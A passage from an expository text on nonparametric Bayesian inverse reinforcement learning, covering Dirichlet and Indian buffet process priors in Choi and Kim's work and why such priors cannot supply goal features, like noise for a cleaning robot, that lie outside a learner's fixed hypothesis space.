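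In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, Choi and Kim (2012) applied the process to whole reward functions. They did not know who had produced each demonstration or how many people there were. After M demonstrations, the prior probability that the next one comes from a new reward function is θ/(M + θ), or 7.7% if M is 12 and θ is 1.

In a simulated motorway with three styles of driver, their method found 3.1 or 3.3 styles on average, depending on the prior. They measured how much worse a driver would do with the learned reward than with the true one. This loss was about 0.35 for their method and 0.52 when they analysed each drive separately. For an earlier clustering method, it was 0.89 with a limit of six styles and 4.53 with a limit of three. They then recorded four people playing the video game *Mario Bros*, three times each. One player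 was good at collecting coins and killing enemies, one collected coins but avoided killing, one killed enemies but avoided coins, and one avoided both and ran for the exit. The method sorted the 12 games into five groups. It put one of the coin collector's games with the all-round player's and split the enemy killer's games between two groups. The rewards it inferred generally matched the four styles. For example, the coin collector's reward was positive for coins and negative for killing.

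Choi and Kim gave the method eight features of the game, including coins and killing. Without a feature for coins, the method could not have represented what the coin collector wanted, however many groups it created.

### An unlimited number of features

A Dirichlet process puts each observation in exactly one group, but a person can have several concerns at once. The Indian buffet process allows for this. The first customer at a buffet with infinitely many dishes takes a random number of them, with an average of γ. Each later customer i takes each already sampled dish with probability m/i, where m is the number of earlier customers who took it, and then tries a random number of new dishes, with an average of γ/i.

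A company could treat households as customers and their concerns as dishes. If γ is 2, the first ten households are expected to raise about 5.9 distinct concerns in total, and the tenth has an 18% chance of raising at least one that no earlier household mentioned. A household can care about both noise and the floor, whereas a model that puts each household in a single group would need a separate group for that combination.

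Choi and Kim used the Indian buffet process differently in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013). They start with yes-or-no features, which they call atomic, and join them with "and" and "not" to build composite ones. For the cleaning robot, "fast" and "hard on the floor" might be atomic features, and "fast and not hard on the floor" a composite one. The atomic features serve as the customers and the composite features as the dishes, so the designers do not have to decide in advance how many composites the robot needs.

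In one test, a simulated agent moved around a grid of coloured objects. It received a reward when close to objects of two particular colours and a penalty when close to only the first. The method summarised the agent's behaviour with four composite features, two of which matched the true rule exactly. An older method that also builds composite features needed 21 and performed worse. In a motorway simulation, the new method again beat the older one but did slightly worse than a method that represents rewards as flexible curves. Choi and Kim also report that their method predicted the routes of San Francisco taxi drivers with high accuracy, using atomic features such as speed limits, numbers of lanes and the sharpness of turns.

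Choi and Kim state that their method assumes an expert supplies every atomic feature that could affect the reward. The prior treats the number of composite features as unbounded, but M atomic features allow at most 3^M different ones, because each atomic feature can appear as it is, appear negated, or be left out. Ten atomic features allow 59,049 composites. The two features "fast" and "hard on the floor" allow nine, none of which describes noise. A taxi driver who avoids a street because of its potholes would pose the same problem, since no combination of speed limits, lanes and turns describes a pothole.

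### Unlimited number, fixed kind

All of these learning methods draw new goals or features from a space fixed in advance. To save computation, Michini and How restrict subgoals further, to places the demonstrator visited. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018), which extends their approach, assumes an infinite collection of subgoals, but each is a state in the learner's existing model. Hansen and Pitman (2000), in *Prediction rules for exchangeable sequences related to species sampling*, describe the general form of such rules, in which the next observation either repeats an earlier value or is a new value drawn from a probability distribution on a given space S.

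If S leaves something out, allowing more draws from S will not add it. A robot can consider infinitely many weightings of speed and floor wear without considering noise. These priors are therefore a good solution when a learner does not know how many goals a person has, but they do not help when it has never conceived of the kind of goal she has.

Such priors could even make matters worse. Suppose the robot uses a Dirichlet process over weightings of speed and floor wear, and its fast plans are also its loud ones. When the person objects to noise, the robot may create a new group for someone who dislikes speed. It has correctly noticed that her behaviour is new but misread the reason for it. It would then propose slow plans, including some that run a loud motor for longer. A catch-all hypothesis without content would have left open what she objected to.

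The robot would have a much larger space of possible goals if it sampled each new goal as a sentence from a language model, but that space would leave out the same kinds of goals that the model's other proposals miss.

The novelty rules of De Morgan, Ewens, and Pitman and Zabell do not need a space S, because they apply to any reason that the robot can recognise when it hears it again. The designers could therefore use them to estimate how much probability to keep outside the robot's current space. Suppose two of the person's five reasons required a feature that the robot lacked when she first gave them. If that 40% rate holds for new reasons, and the probability of a new reason is 16.7%, the chance that her next objection will involve a value the robot cannot represent is about 6.7%. The robot could use the Dirichlet process for the other 10%, which covers new reasons that it can already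 represent. Five reasons are far too few to estimate the 40% rate reliably, but the company could measure it across many homes by recording, for every new reason, whether engineers had to add a feature before the robot could act on it.
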